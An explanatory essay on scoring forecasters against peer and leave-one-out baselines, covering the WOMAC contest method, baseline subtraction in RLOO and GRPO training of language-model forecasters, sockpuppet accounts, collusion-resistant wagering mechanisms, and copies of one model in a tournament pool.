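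Some developers train models on a target of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* used the 512 highest-volume yes/no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and treated each market price as the true probability. Its trained Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, significantly outperformed the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 when both worked from a few paragraphs of summarized information. The models didn't trade, so the price already excluded them. But they learned to predict the price that goes with a given summary, which equals the event's probability only if the market is calibrated and its price reflects the information in the summary. That is plausible for busy markets and less so for thin ones.

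### WOMAC

The most developed peer target is in *WOMAC* ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), a method for choosing the winner of a forecasting contest. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% but happens anyway. A skilled forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.88 against the outcome. If the organizer instead compares her forecast with a good crowd's forecast of 4%, her squared error is 0.0004.

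The method builds a separate reference for every forecaster on every question, so a contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions needs 84,150 references. For each one, the organizer sets aside one forecaster's reports and one question's outcome, then uses everyone else's forecasts and the outcomes of the remaining questions to learn how best to combine forecasts. The organizer then applies that combination to the others' forecasts on that question to get the reference. The forecaster's error is the squared distance between her forecast and her reference, summed over the questions, and the lowest total wins.

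Most contests have more forecasters than questions, which makes it hard to learn a weight for each person. The preferred version of *WOMAC* therefore takes a simple average of the forecasts from the most accurate few percent of peers, judged by actual outcomes.

The method is deterministic, unlike the lottery contests described earlier. *WOMAC* reports no known use of lottery contests in a meaningful competition. It also cites a result that the lottery method needs on the order of n log n questions to find the best of n forecasters, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest.

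*WOMAC* tests its method on two sets of forecasts about yes/no events. The first includes the 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten Prediction Contest. The second comes from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, run by a US intelligence research agency. Removing less active users and less popular questions left 304 forecasters and 58 questions in the second set.

For each of several training sizes from 5 to 40 questions, the researchers drew 150 random samples, each with 10 held-out questions. They scored everyone on the training questions against the outcomes and, separately, against the peer references. They then checked which score better predicted people's squared error against the outcomes of the held-out questions. The peer-based score had the higher correlation on both datasets, whether they compared scores or ranks.

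The advantage shrank as the number of training questions grew, as expected if it came from removing luck. It was also smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, but that dataset is the weaker test because its forecasters could have skipped up to half the questions, and the researchers filled the gaps with the average outcome. Averaging roughly the top 5% of peers gave the most accurate reference, but other cut-offs and smaller pools of 100, 400 or 1,000 forecasters worked nearly as well.

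These are good results for measuring skill from a short contest. They don't show how people would forecast if they knew the method, because everyone in the data took part under other rules. *WOMAC* acknowledges this and says that the method's complexity makes it "challenging to analyze incentives directly".

Its truthfulness theorem covers an ideal contest in which the organizer scores forecasts against the true probabilities. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium if, for example, forecasters start with no view about the answer and make independent, normally distributed errors around the truth. A reference built from peers' forecasts only estimates those probabilities. If the best forecasters all rely on the same mistaken poll, their average will contain the same error.

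*WOMAC* considers whether people would try to predict their peers instead of the event, and calls this unlikely to matter because outcomes determine which peers count. This is only partly reassuring. Selecting accurate peers makes the reference more likely to reflect everything a typical forecaster knows, in which case her best guess at the reference is close to her own belief. But someone who believes 80% and knows that the top forecasters say 50% still does best by reporting 50%. Even if she has better information than they do, reporting 80% gives her an error of 0.09 on that question.

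The method also leaves a forecaster in other people's references. In the larger dataset, the top 5% of a forecaster's peers is about 84 people, so none of them can move a rival's reference much. In a contest with a hundred entrants, the top 5% is about five people, and each supplies a fifth of the reference. One of those five could try to win by moving her rivals' references away from their forecasts, since a small misreport worsens her own score only slightly.

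### Subtracting a baseline in training

Much recent work trains language models to forecast by trial and error. The model generates several answers to the same question, each ending in a probability, and a training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In policy-gradient methods, the update for each answer is its reward multiplied by the gradient of the log of the model's probability of generating that answer. This gradient is the direction to change the model's parameters to make the answer more likely.

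Brier scores are never positive, so with raw rewards the algorithm makes every sampled answer less likely, especially the bad ones. Most of the reward also depends on luck. An answer of 80% scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, and this difference is far bigger than the difference in score between 80% and any sensible alternative. Developers subtract a baseline from the rewards to reduce this noise.

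Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it adjusts. Write π(p) for the probability that the model gives answer p, and ∇ for the gradient. The average of ∇ ln π(p) over the model's answers is

Σ π(p) ∇ ln π(p) = Σ ∇π(p) = ∇ Σ π(p) = ∇1 = 0.

The baseline adds nothing on average because it multiplies a term that averages zero. This holds even if the baseline depends on the outcome. The model answers without access to the outcome, so that term averages zero whether or not the event happens.

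The mean reward of the other sampled answers meets this condition. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses it as the baseline. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) traces the algorithm to 2019 work by Kool and colleagues. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead subtracts the mean reward of all G answers, including the one it is adjusting. By the same algebra as for an average-of-scores baseline, this multiplies the RLOO difference by (G − 1)/G, which is 3/4 with four answers and 15/16 with sixteen. The factor changes the size of the expected update but not its direction.

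The formula is the same as on a forecasting platform, but its purpose in training is different. A platform leaves a person out of her own baseline so that she can't gain by influencing it. A training algorithm treats the baseline as a fixed number and doesn't search for ways to lower it, so the only concern is whether the update is right on average.

Subtracting a human crowd's or a market's score on the same question from each answer's score doesn't change the result of this calculation, because every score and the group's mean fall by the same amount. A model trained with RLOO or GRPO to beat the market therefore receives the same updates as one trained on raw scores. But a market baseline can reduce noise in methods that sample only one answer per question, because they have no group mean to subtract.

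The market's score cancels out of training only if it is simply subtracted from the model's score. If the developer instead gives a fixed reward for beating the market and nothing otherwise, training can favor dishonest answers. With the market at 90% and a true probability of 60%, an answer of 91% beats the market 60% of the time, while an honest answer of 60% beats it only 40% of the time.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

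Standard GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts easy and hard questions on a common scale, which is convenient in mathematics, where each problem has a fixed answer. In forecasting, the standard deviation depends on how the question resolves, so the division changes what the model learns to report.

The table shows the case of two sampled answers, 70% and 80%.

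| Reward used in the update | 70%, if yes | 80%, if yes | 70%, if no | 80%, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.49 | −0.64 |
| Minus the other answer's score (RLOO) | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Minus the group mean | −0.025 | +0.025 | +0.075 | −0.075 |
| Minus the group mean, then divided (GRPO) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the true probability is 60%. Under RLOO, the 80% answer has an average adjusted reward of 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.15 = −0.03, so training correctly favours 70%. After the division, its average is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so training favours 80%. Before the division, the 80% answer loses three times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does, and the division makes the two amounts equal. With two answers, GRPO amounts to a contest won by the answer closer to the outcome, and it rewards exaggeration for the same reason such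 contests do.

Larger groups have the same problem. When a model's answers cluster around p, the spread of their scores is proportional to how steeply the score changes at p. For the Brier score, the slope is 2(1 − p) if the event happens and 2p, in the other direction, if it doesn't. At 80% these are 0.4 and 1.6, so dividing by the spread gives "no" outcomes only a quarter of their proper weight relative to "yes" outcomes. In general, the model moves towards a target whose odds are

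(true odds) × (odds of the model's current forecast).

If the true probability is 80% and the model already reports it, the target odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1 (94%). Once the model reaches 94%, the target is 64 to 1 (98.5%). Training therefore pushes forecasts towards 100% for events with a true probability above 50%, and towards 0% for those below 50%. This is a milder version of the fault in skill scores that divide by the baseline's squared error.

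Bereket and Leskovec describe this feedback loop for the log and Brier scores, and conjecture that it affects strictly proper scores more generally. When answers are tightly clustered and the score is smooth, the effect follows from properness. Reporting p honestly can be optimal only if the two slopes are in the ratio (1 − p) to p, which gives the formula above. Early in training, when answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two standard deviations are equal and the division does little harm.

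For questions with more than two possible answers, *AlphaBet* proves that the division leaves the target unchanged only if the scores have the same standard deviation under every outcome. Otherwise it can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or move probability from one answer to another. It always sharpens or preserves the forecast if the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations. The proof applies to answers based on the same evidence, but in practice the model runs separate searches for each attempt.

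Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect in two experiments with the log score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known probability, and a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. In the second, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. They compared RLOO, GRPO with and without the division, and PPO, which trains a separate model to estimate the baseline.

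| Method | Calibration error, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, standard GRPO eventually reported 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it, as the formula predicts. Accuracy barely changed in either experiment, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. The gene result overstates the problem a careful developer would see, because GRPO's validation reward began falling early and Bereket and Leskovec let training continue to find out where it would settle.

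Real-world forecasting shows the same pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, using the Brier score. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme. These extreme forecasts don't prove overconfidence, since many market questions have near-certain answers, but the model also gave a probability of 100% on questions where its own written reasoning expressed doubt.

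Removing the division caused that model to mix Chinese with English or produce gibberish in some answers. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and trained on 100,000 more questions, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On 1,265 test questions, the resulting model had a mean squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.215 before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market.

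*AlphaBet* provides the most direct test on current events. It trained GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model, with and without the division and kept everything else the same. The errors below use the version of the Brier score that sums over all possible answers and runs from 0 to 2. An unusable answer counts as 2.

| Reward used in training | Error with the division | Error without it | Unusable answers with and without, of 3,188 |
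|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 and 3 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 and 13 |

The extra unusable answers could account for about half of the 0.090 gap in the first row, but not for the gap in the second row, where the two versions had almost the same number of them. When *AlphaBet* compared only questions on which both versions gave usable answers, the division still made the forecasts significantly worse under either reward. It mainly hurt calibration, and the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

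Training on market prices should largely avoid the problem even with the division, because a price doesn't depend on how the question later resolves. But this requires a trustworthy price for each question, and Bereket and Leskovec point out that good probability estimates often aren't available in advance. A developer who trains on outcomes can use RLOO, or GRPO without the division. If the rewards need rescaling, the developer can safely divide them all by a constant chosen in advance.

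## Sockpuppet accounts

A leave-one-out baseline excludes the account being scored but not its owner's other accounts, so someone who runs several accounts chooses part of her own baseline. Theorists call such extra accounts sybils, and call a payment scheme sybilproof if nobody gains by splitting into several identities.

If a forecaster runs several accounts and keeps the money the platform pays to each, an average-of-scores baseline gives her no reason to lie on any of them, but it pays her several times for one forecast. If she cares only about one main account, she can make bad forecasts on the others to lower that account's baseline.

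### Several paid accounts

Suppose one owner controls k of the N accounts on a question, and the platform awards each account its own score minus the average of the other N − 1 scores. If she raises one account's score by a point, that account gains a point and each of her other k − 1 accounts loses 1/(N − 1) of a point. Her total rises by (N − k)/(N − 1), which is positive as long as anyone else takes part, so she does best by reporting her true belief on every account.

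All her accounts then earn the same score S. If the other people's scores average A, her total pay is

[k(N − k)/(N − 1)] × (S − A).

The table shows this multiplier when there are 20 honest others, so that N is 20 + k.

| Accounts she runs | Pay as a multiple of one account's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 |

Each new account adds less than the one before because it is also included in the baselines of her existing accounts. The multiple always stays below 20, the number of honest others. The peer-relative scores sum to zero, so all her gains come from those 20 people, and none of them can lose more to her than the difference between her score and theirs.

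Extra accounts multiply losses too, which should deter people who forecast badly but doesn't deter people who copy. In the running example, one account that copies the others' 50% mean earns 0.025 on the Brier scale whatever happens, as shown earlier. Five accounts that copy the mean earn 0.0625 between them, and their owner doesn't need to know anything about the event.

When the baseline is a leave-one-out mean forecast, a second account also restores the incentive to shade forecasts. Suppose the fifth forecaster opens one. Each of her accounts now supplies a fifth of the other's baseline, the same weight her report had when the platform included it in her own baseline. Her best report on both accounts is again 75% instead of 80%.

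### Sacrificed accounts

Now suppose she wants a high score on only one account. Metaculus gives medals to top tournament participants, for example, and a medal on a second account may be worth little to her. Her report on the main account doesn't affect that account's baseline, so she still reports honestly there, but she can raise its relative score by making the worst possible forecasts on her other accounts.

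For example, a forecaster and 20 honest others might all believe and report 90% on a question. If she adds one puppet account at 0.1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus allows, the puppet's expected log score is 589 points below everyone else's, in Metaculus's units. Each honest account, including her main one, has 21 others in its baseline, so each gains 589/21, or about 28 points, on average, while the puppet loses 589.

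This is a gamble. Each honest account gains 32 points if the event happens but loses 11 if it doesn't, because the puppet then scores well. She can remove the risk by adding a second puppet that forecasts 99.9%. One of the two puppets is then badly wrong whatever the outcome, and her main account gains 30 points if the event happens and 10 if it doesn't.

The attack is limited because the 20 honest forecasters gain exactly as much as she does, so she moves ahead only of people who skipped the question. Sempere and Lawsen make this point about a hypothetical forecaster with many puppet accounts, who benefits as long as the questions she chooses are "relatively unique". Ten questions like the one above would raise a main account from 600 points to 880. If prizes depend on squared totals, a rival who stayed at 600 would win less than half as much as she does.

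Another reason obscure questions are the best targets is that a puppet adds more to the main account's score when fewer honest forecasters have answered. With only five, the same puppet adds 98 points instead of 28. With none, it adds the full 589.

Such a puppet would be easy to notice. One that reported 50% would only look uninformed, but it would add less than two points to the main account's score. Using the Brier score would limit the damage but not remove it. Under that score, a puppet that reported 0% would raise every honest account's expected relative score by 0.039, which is more than the figure *Foresight Arena* gives for a typical edge over a good prediction market.

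The choice of baseline matters more. In the next table, the main account and the 20 honest accounts still report 90%, and every puppet reports 0.1%. In the second row, each puppet has a tenth of an established account's weight because it has no track record.

| Leave-one-out baseline | Main account's gain, 1 puppet | 5 puppets | 21 puppets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of scores | 28 | 118 | 302 |
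| Average of scores, weighted by track record | 3 | 14 | 56 |
| Score of the mean forecast | 0.8 | 10 | 47 |
| Score of the median forecast | 0 | 0 | 589 |

A single forecast of 0.1% badly distorts an average of log scores, but it moves the mean forecast only from 90% to about 86%. The median doesn't move at all until there are as many puppets as honest forecasters, and then it fails completely. In practice, honest forecasts would be more spread out, so a puppet would normally shift the median a little. If the 20 honest forecasts were spaced one point apart from 80% to 99%, one puppet would lower the median from 89.5% to 89%.

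GJ Open uses the median of the scores, which resists a few sockpuppets in the same way. Sempere and Lawsen name both GJ Open and Metaculus as possible targets, but the attack is much less of a threat on GJ Open unless a question has very few forecasters.

Track-record weights protect the baseline only against new accounts. An owner can have a puppet copy the crowd for a year to earn a respectable record, then use it for bad forecasts. Recency weights make the problem worse, because the formula described earlier gives the newest of 21 forecasts 13% of the weight instead of 5%. If a platform applied those weights to an average of log scores, the main account's gain would rise from 28 points to about 77.

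### Weighting scores by money

Economists and computer scientists who study betting have a different remedy: they weight money instead of accounts. In Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule, every participant has the same amount at risk, so entering twice doubles a person's influence on the payments. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) write in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* that such rules "encourage pseudonyms".

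Their alternative, the Brier betting mechanism, asks each person i for a forecast pᵢ and a stake mᵢ. If M is the total staked and S is the Brier score, the person gets the stake back plus a profit or loss of

mᵢ × [S(pᵢ, x) − Σⱼ (mⱼ/M) × S(pⱼ, x)].

The sum is an average of everyone's scores, including person i's, weighted by stake. The bracket always lies between −1 and 1, so nobody can lose more than they staked. The profits and losses add up to zero.

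The formula can also be written as a set of bets between pairs of people:

Σⱼ (mᵢmⱼ/M) × [S(pᵢ, x) − S(pⱼ, x)].

Person i wins money from everyone who forecast less accurately and pays everyone who forecast more accurately. The term in which j equals i is always zero because it compares person i's forecast with itself, so including the scored forecaster does no harm here.

If someone splits a stake among several accounts with the same forecast, their total payment and everyone else's payments stay the same, because those accounts affect the average only through their combined stake. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) prove this in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* for any strictly proper score with values between 0 and 1, which excludes the ordinary log score. They also prove that a group of people with the same belief maximizes its total expected payment only if every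 member reports that belief.

This result would not hold if the baseline left the forecaster out. For a case where 20 others stake $1 each and one person stakes $5, the table gives her expected profit as a multiple of S − A, the gap between her score and the others' average.

| Stake-weighted average of scores | $5 on one account | $1 on each of five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Own account left out | 5.00 | 4.17 |
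| Own account included | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the first row, a good forecaster gains by merging her accounts, and a bad one gains by splitting them. Two strangers with the same good forecast would also gain by pooling their stakes under one name. Lambert and colleagues note in the 2008 paper that the factor (N − 1)/N, which comes from including a person's own score, is necessary for sybilproofness. On an ordinary platform, that factor only changes the scale of the scores, but in a betting pool it determines whether someone can profit by splitting an account.

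Staking money also makes it expensive to sacrifice an account. If everyone stakes $1 on the earlier 90% question, a puppet account that forecasts 0% loses 77 cents on average, and the main account gains less than 4 cents.

A rich person can still stake more. In the running example, if each of the five forecasters stakes $10, the fifth expects a profit of $0.92. Staking $20 raises that to $1.53, whether she uses one account or two. Influence is proportional to the total stake, however many accounts it is split across. On a free platform, each new account adds weight at no cost, so the theorem offers no protection. To prevent this, a platform without stakes would have to give each person a fixed total weight, which would require knowing who owns which account.

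The 2014 paper proves that Brier betting is essentially the only mechanism with a particular set of properties, including sybilproofness and anonymity. The proof assumes that people don't change their beliefs when they learn what others think. If they do, reports can be slightly biased, because the total amount staked may be a clue to the outcome. The bias disappears as each person's share of the total wealth shrinks.

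### Profit without information

Even under a sybilproof mechanism, people can make money without knowing anything. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014) show in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that whenever the other participants disagree, some range of forecasts guarantees a profit, which they call arbitrage. Against forecasts of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% with equal stakes, any report strictly between 47.6% and 52.4% makes money whatever the outcome. Someone who believes 80% still expects to earn more by reporting 80% than by taking the guaranteed profit. A person looking for arbitrage also has to guess what the others will report, because everyone bets at the same time.

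Chen and colleagues' repair uses the other kind of leave-one-out baseline, scoring each person against a single forecast that combines everybody else's reports and stakes. Anyone who copies that forecast earns exactly zero, and the organizer keeps the money that copiers would have won. Chen and colleagues show that a mechanism whose payments vary smoothly with the reports must compare each person's score with the score of one forecast that doesn't depend on her report, if the mechanism is to be truthful, rule out arbitrage, and never give an honest person a negative expected profit by her own estimate. For a subclass of these mechanisms, they also prove that splitting a stake never raises a person's expected profit.

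A leave-one-out baseline can make pay less fair, because a person can expect to earn more when a rival's forecast becomes, in her view, more accurate. Suppose three people with equal stakes report 10%, 40% and 70%. The mean of the first and third reports is 40%, so the second person earns nothing. If the first person changes to 40%, which the second believes is correct, the second person's baseline rises to 55% and she expects to make a profit.

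### People who collude

One person with five accounts has only one belief, so they can't make the gains available to two people who disagree. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that two such people can raise their joint pay under any strictly proper score for a yes/no event, without risk or new information.

Suppose one believes 40% and the other 80%, and they agree that both will report 60%.

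| | Joint Brier score if yes | Joint Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports of 40% and 80% | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Both report 60% | −0.32 | −0.72 |

The two forecasters together gain 0.08 whether or not the event happens, and they can divide the gain so that both are better off. The gain grows with the square of the difference between their beliefs. Someone who sees the two identical reports can't infer those beliefs. Any joint report between 55.3% and 63.2%, not just 60%, gives the pair a higher combined score than honest reports would, whatever the outcome.

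A relative score reduces a coalition's gain but doesn't remove it. When the baseline is a leave-one-out average of scores, a coalition of k people in a group of N keeps a fraction (N − k)/(N − 1) of the gain, the same factor that applied to several accounts with one owner. Two people in a group of ten keep 0.071 of the 0.08. The money comes from people outside the coalition, who earn less for honest work and have less reason to take part. A coalition of everybody would therefore gain nothing, and in a large group the most profitable coalition contains half of the participants.

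Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, submits the average on behalf of each of them, and pays each customer what an honest entry would have earned. The portal keeps the difference, which is always positive if its customers disagree. On the platform, the customers would look like people who had reached a consensus.

Under the Brier score, colluders can all report the average of their forecasts, which leaves an equally weighted crowd mean unchanged. But measures of individual skill become meaningless, and a platform that weights some forecasters more than others gets the wrong crowd forecast. Collusion is also easier than it sounds in some settings. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that organizers often put forecasters in small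 groups to discuss a question before they report.

### Schemes that resist collusion

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper scheme could prevent forecasters from colluding. With two forecasters, the organizer can do so by paying each one their own score minus the other's. The payments always sum to zero, so the pair can't gain by colluding. Strictly proper schemes can also prevent collusion in larger groups, but making the payments sum to zero is no longer enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that a smaller coalition can still take money from the rest of the group.

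Freeman and colleagues found a partial solution for forecasts that stay at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%. Their payments depend on the sum of everyone's reports raised to a high power. For five forecasters limited to reports between 10% and 90%, Freeman and colleagues put the largest payment at about 10¹³ units. The organizer can scale all payments down, but then forecasters whose average is near 50% earn almost nothing whatever they report. The scheme is also no use for ranking forecasters, since someone who reports 100% for an event that happens may earn no more than someone who reports 0%.

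They consider a second scheme more practical. It gives everybody the score of the median report, plus a bonus that can depend simply on whether a person's own report was on the right side of 50%. Honesty is never worse than lying under this scheme and is sometimes better. On a leaderboard, though, only the bonus would separate people.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, used a leave-one-out mean to show that a contract function can be both strictly proper and arbitrage-free. In the simplest version, each of N forecasters receives her own Brier score minus (N − 1)² times the Brier score of the others' mean forecast. The formula needs a further term only if the organizer accepts forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

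For example, suppose the pair who believe 40% and 80% are in a group of five, and the other three average 50%. The multiplier is 4², or 16. If the pair both report 60% instead, their own scores improve by a total of 0.08. But each is also in the other's baseline, and the penalty for those two baselines rises by the same amount. Any reports with the same sum give the pair the same total, and changing the sum loses them money under one of the two outcomes.

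The large multiplier makes the payment a very poor measure of skill. In this group of five, a forecaster's own score can vary by at most 1, while the part that depends on the others can vary by 16. With 22 forecasters the multiplier is 441.

Neyman and Roughgarden's result also covers only risk-free gains. Coalition members might still find an agreement that each expects to be profitable, and the 2021 paper leaves open whether any scheme can prevent this. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to prevent such agreements by using random draws. In one version, the organizer pairs forecasters at random and pays each the difference between the two scores. In another, the organizer arranges them in a random ring and compares each with the person behind.

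The claim doesn't hold for people who can share their winnings. Before the draw, every other participant is equally likely to be a forecaster's opponent, so her expected payment is her score minus the average of the others' scores. This is the same expected payment as under the competitive rule, but the actual payment depends more on luck. In a group of 22, the pair who both report 60% still gain 0.076 on average, whether or not the event happens. Edwards's proof for random pairs covers only colluders who are drawn against each other, and the proof for rings covers only colluders who are next to each other.

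### A network that pays automated forecasters

Infinite Games, a forecasting contest on the Bittensor blockchain network, shows how these incentives can combine when money is at stake. Its participants, called miners, run programs that assign probabilities to yes/no questions. According to Infinite Games' *Becoming a Miner*, a miner receives a new request every three to five minutes and earns TAO, Bittensor's currency, in line with its score. The developers expected miners to use large language models, according to Metaculus' *Infinite Games*, a code repository archived in December 2025.

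According to Taostats' *testnet 101* (2024), the contest began with a plain squared-error score on Polymarket questions. A later design, which appears to belong to the same network, gives each miner a peer score like Metaculus's. It adds up each miner's scores over a rolling set of recent questions and, like Metaculus's tournaments, pays in proportion to the square of each positive total.

Squaring magnifies two opposing effects of extra accounts. They lower the total of each account the owner already has, which makes them less profitable, but they also lower every rival's total, which makes them more profitable. Suppose that over the rolling period, ten of the owner's 20 rivals score 10 points above the rivals' average, the other ten score 10 points below it, and the owner's forecasts score 20 points above it.

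| Accounts she runs | Total for each of her accounts | Total for each of the ten better rivals | Her share of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 8.6 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7 | 6.3 | 78% |
| 20 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 100% |

The weaker rivals earn nothing in any of these cases. With 20 accounts, she raises the average so much that the better rivals earn nothing either, even though their forecasts haven't changed. A registration fee would limit this only if it exceeded what an additional account could earn.

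Sacrificed accounts are much less useful here. A miner who submits no forecast gets the worst possible score on that question, so everyone has a strong reason to answer every question. A puppet's losses therefore add the same number of points to every active miner's total, which narrows the relative gaps between totals. If the owner above had one good account and added a puppet that scored 589 points below the rivals' average, her share of the rewards would fall from 31% to 12%, and the ten weaker rivals would rise above zero and start to earn money. So only below-average miners might want to sacrifice an account.

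The design also clips forecasts to between 0.1 and 0.99 to limit how much a miner can lose from one confident mistake. If the lower limit really is 0.1, a puppet on the earlier 90% question would lose only 176 points instead of 589. But a miner who believes that an event has a 2% chance would get no credit for knowing that it is less likely than 10%. A lower limit of 0.01 would be symmetric with the upper limit of 0.99, and the puppet would then lose 382 points.

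New miners receive a score of zero on questions that opened before they registered. This is reasonable for real newcomers, since an average miner earns zero. But the rule also lets a miner with a large negative total abandon the account and start again at zero under a new name, instead of waiting for the bad results to drop out of the rolling total.

Under a more recent plan for Bittensor's Subnet 6, which TAOisTheKey (2025) identifies as Infinite Games, miners submit forecasting agents instead of forecasts. The network runs the agents and can see their code, so it can easily detect an owner who enters the same program five times. It is harder to decide what to do about five programs with different code that all ask the same language model the same question.

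## Copies of one model in the pool

Several entries in a forecasting tournament can use the same language model without anyone meaning to cheat. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by Mantic, the most successful tournament recipe so far combines an off-the-shelf model with software that gathers context for each question. Rival teams can pick the same model, and one developer may run it several times with different settings. A leave-one-out baseline excludes only the entry being scored, so the other entries that use the same model remain in the baseline.

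Copies of one model may share errors, choices or both. Two copies share an error if, for example, they misread a news article in the same way. They share a choice if one decision sets both reports, as when a developer adjusts a prompt that all their bots use. Shared errors make scores harder to interpret, but honest reporting remains optimal. When choices are shared, dishonest reports can earn a higher expected score than honest ones.

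### Shared errors

The exclusion result holds however strongly a forecaster's belief correlates with its baseline, as long as its report doesn't change the baseline. Suppose ten bots answer a question. Six are copies of a model that believes 80%, and the other four average 50%. If each copy is rewarded only for its own relative score and treats the other nine reports as fixed, moving from 80% to 75% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0025 and leaves its baseline unchanged. This is true even if the copy can predict what the other five copies will report.

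The copies do change what the score measures. If k of the N entries are identical copies, then each copy's baseline contains k − 1 others like it. The copy share is the fraction of the baseline that they supply, s = (k − 1)/(N − 1). With an average-of-scores baseline, a copy that scores S while the remaining entries average A receives

S − [sS + (1 − s)A] = (1 − s)(S − A) = [(N − k)/(N − 1)] × (S − A).

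With six copies in a pool of ten, s is 5/9 and each copy keeps 44% of its lead. If the other four bots report 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, the lead shrinks from 0.115 to 0.051. If all ten are copies, every score is zero, however good or bad the model is. Mantic uses this property to measure disagreement among forecasters through the variation in their Peer scores, which is zero when they all agree.

A score-of-aggregate baseline shrinks the lead even more. Under the Brier score, an honest copy's expected lead over the mean forecast is the squared difference between the two forecasts, so it falls to (1 − s)² of its former size. In the example, that is 20%, a drop from 0.09 to 0.018.

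Real copies of a model rarely make identical forecasts. Alur and colleagues describe separate runs of their system as unstable, because one run may miss a key piece of information or rely too heavily on the wrong base rate. In the results given earlier, averaging ten runs lowered the mean squared error by 0.0042. That is also the average squared distance between the runs and their mean, so a typical run was about six percentage points from the mean. With an average-of-scores baseline, the copies' average lead is still multiplied by (N − k)/(N − 1), even though some copies do better than others.

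The shrinkage moves the zero point, but it doesn't change the order of the bots on a single question when the baseline is an average of scores. In the example, the six copies each have an expected score of +0.051, and the expected scores of the other four bots average −0.077. The shift matters when a platform gives zero a special meaning, as Metaculus does by paying prizes on squared positive totals, and when someone compares scores from different seasons. Metaculus keeps a simple control bot, Metac-gpt-4o, in its tournaments for such comparisons, and its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* reports that other bots improved relative to the control from one quarter to the next.

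### When one policy sets every copy's report

Suppose the developer chooses one report for all six copies to maximize their total relative score. With an average-of-scores baseline, honest reporting is still the best policy unless every entry is a copy. The same is true for one person with several paid accounts.

With the score of the mean forecast as the baseline, the other copies have the same effect as a forecaster's own report in a self-inclusive baseline. If the model believes q and the other bots average b, the best common report is

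p = (q + sb)/(1 + s),

which is the earlier formula with the copy share in place of the self-weight. For six copies in ten, with q at 0.8 and b at 0.5, it gives 0.693. A single forecaster whose own report made up a tenth of a self-inclusive baseline would report 0.773. So a leave-one-out baseline full of copies can distort reports more than a baseline that never excluded anyone.

The next table varies the number of copies among ten bots. The model still believes 80% and the other bots still average 50%.

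| Copies | Copy share s | Lead kept, average of scores | Lead kept if honest, score of the mean | Best common report, score of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 11% | 89% | 79% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% | 44% | 72.5% |
| 6 | 56% | 44% | 20% | 69.3% |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | 1% | 65.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | any |

The six copies each raise their expected relative score from 0.018 to 0.026 by reporting 69.3% instead of 80%. A developer could arrive at this policy by accident, by testing several ways of adjusting their bots' forecasts on past tournaments and keeping the one that gives the bots the highest average relative score. This test will favour forecasts that are too close to the rest of the field.

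### Whose reward a sample gets

The same problem can arise when a developer trains a model on groups of its own answers. RLOO and GRPO, the training methods described earlier, credit each sampled answer with its own reward. A developer could instead credit every answer with the group's total, perhaps because the product is a team of agents.

Suppose the group consists of six answers of 80%, four outside forecasts average 50%, and each answer's reward is its Brier score minus the score of the mean of the other nine. If one answer changes to 75%, its own expected reward falls by 0.0025. But the change also lowers the baseline for the other five answers, so each of them gains about 0.0015, and the group's total rises by about 0.0051. Training on individual rewards therefore discourages the change, while training on the group's total pushes the model towards 69%.

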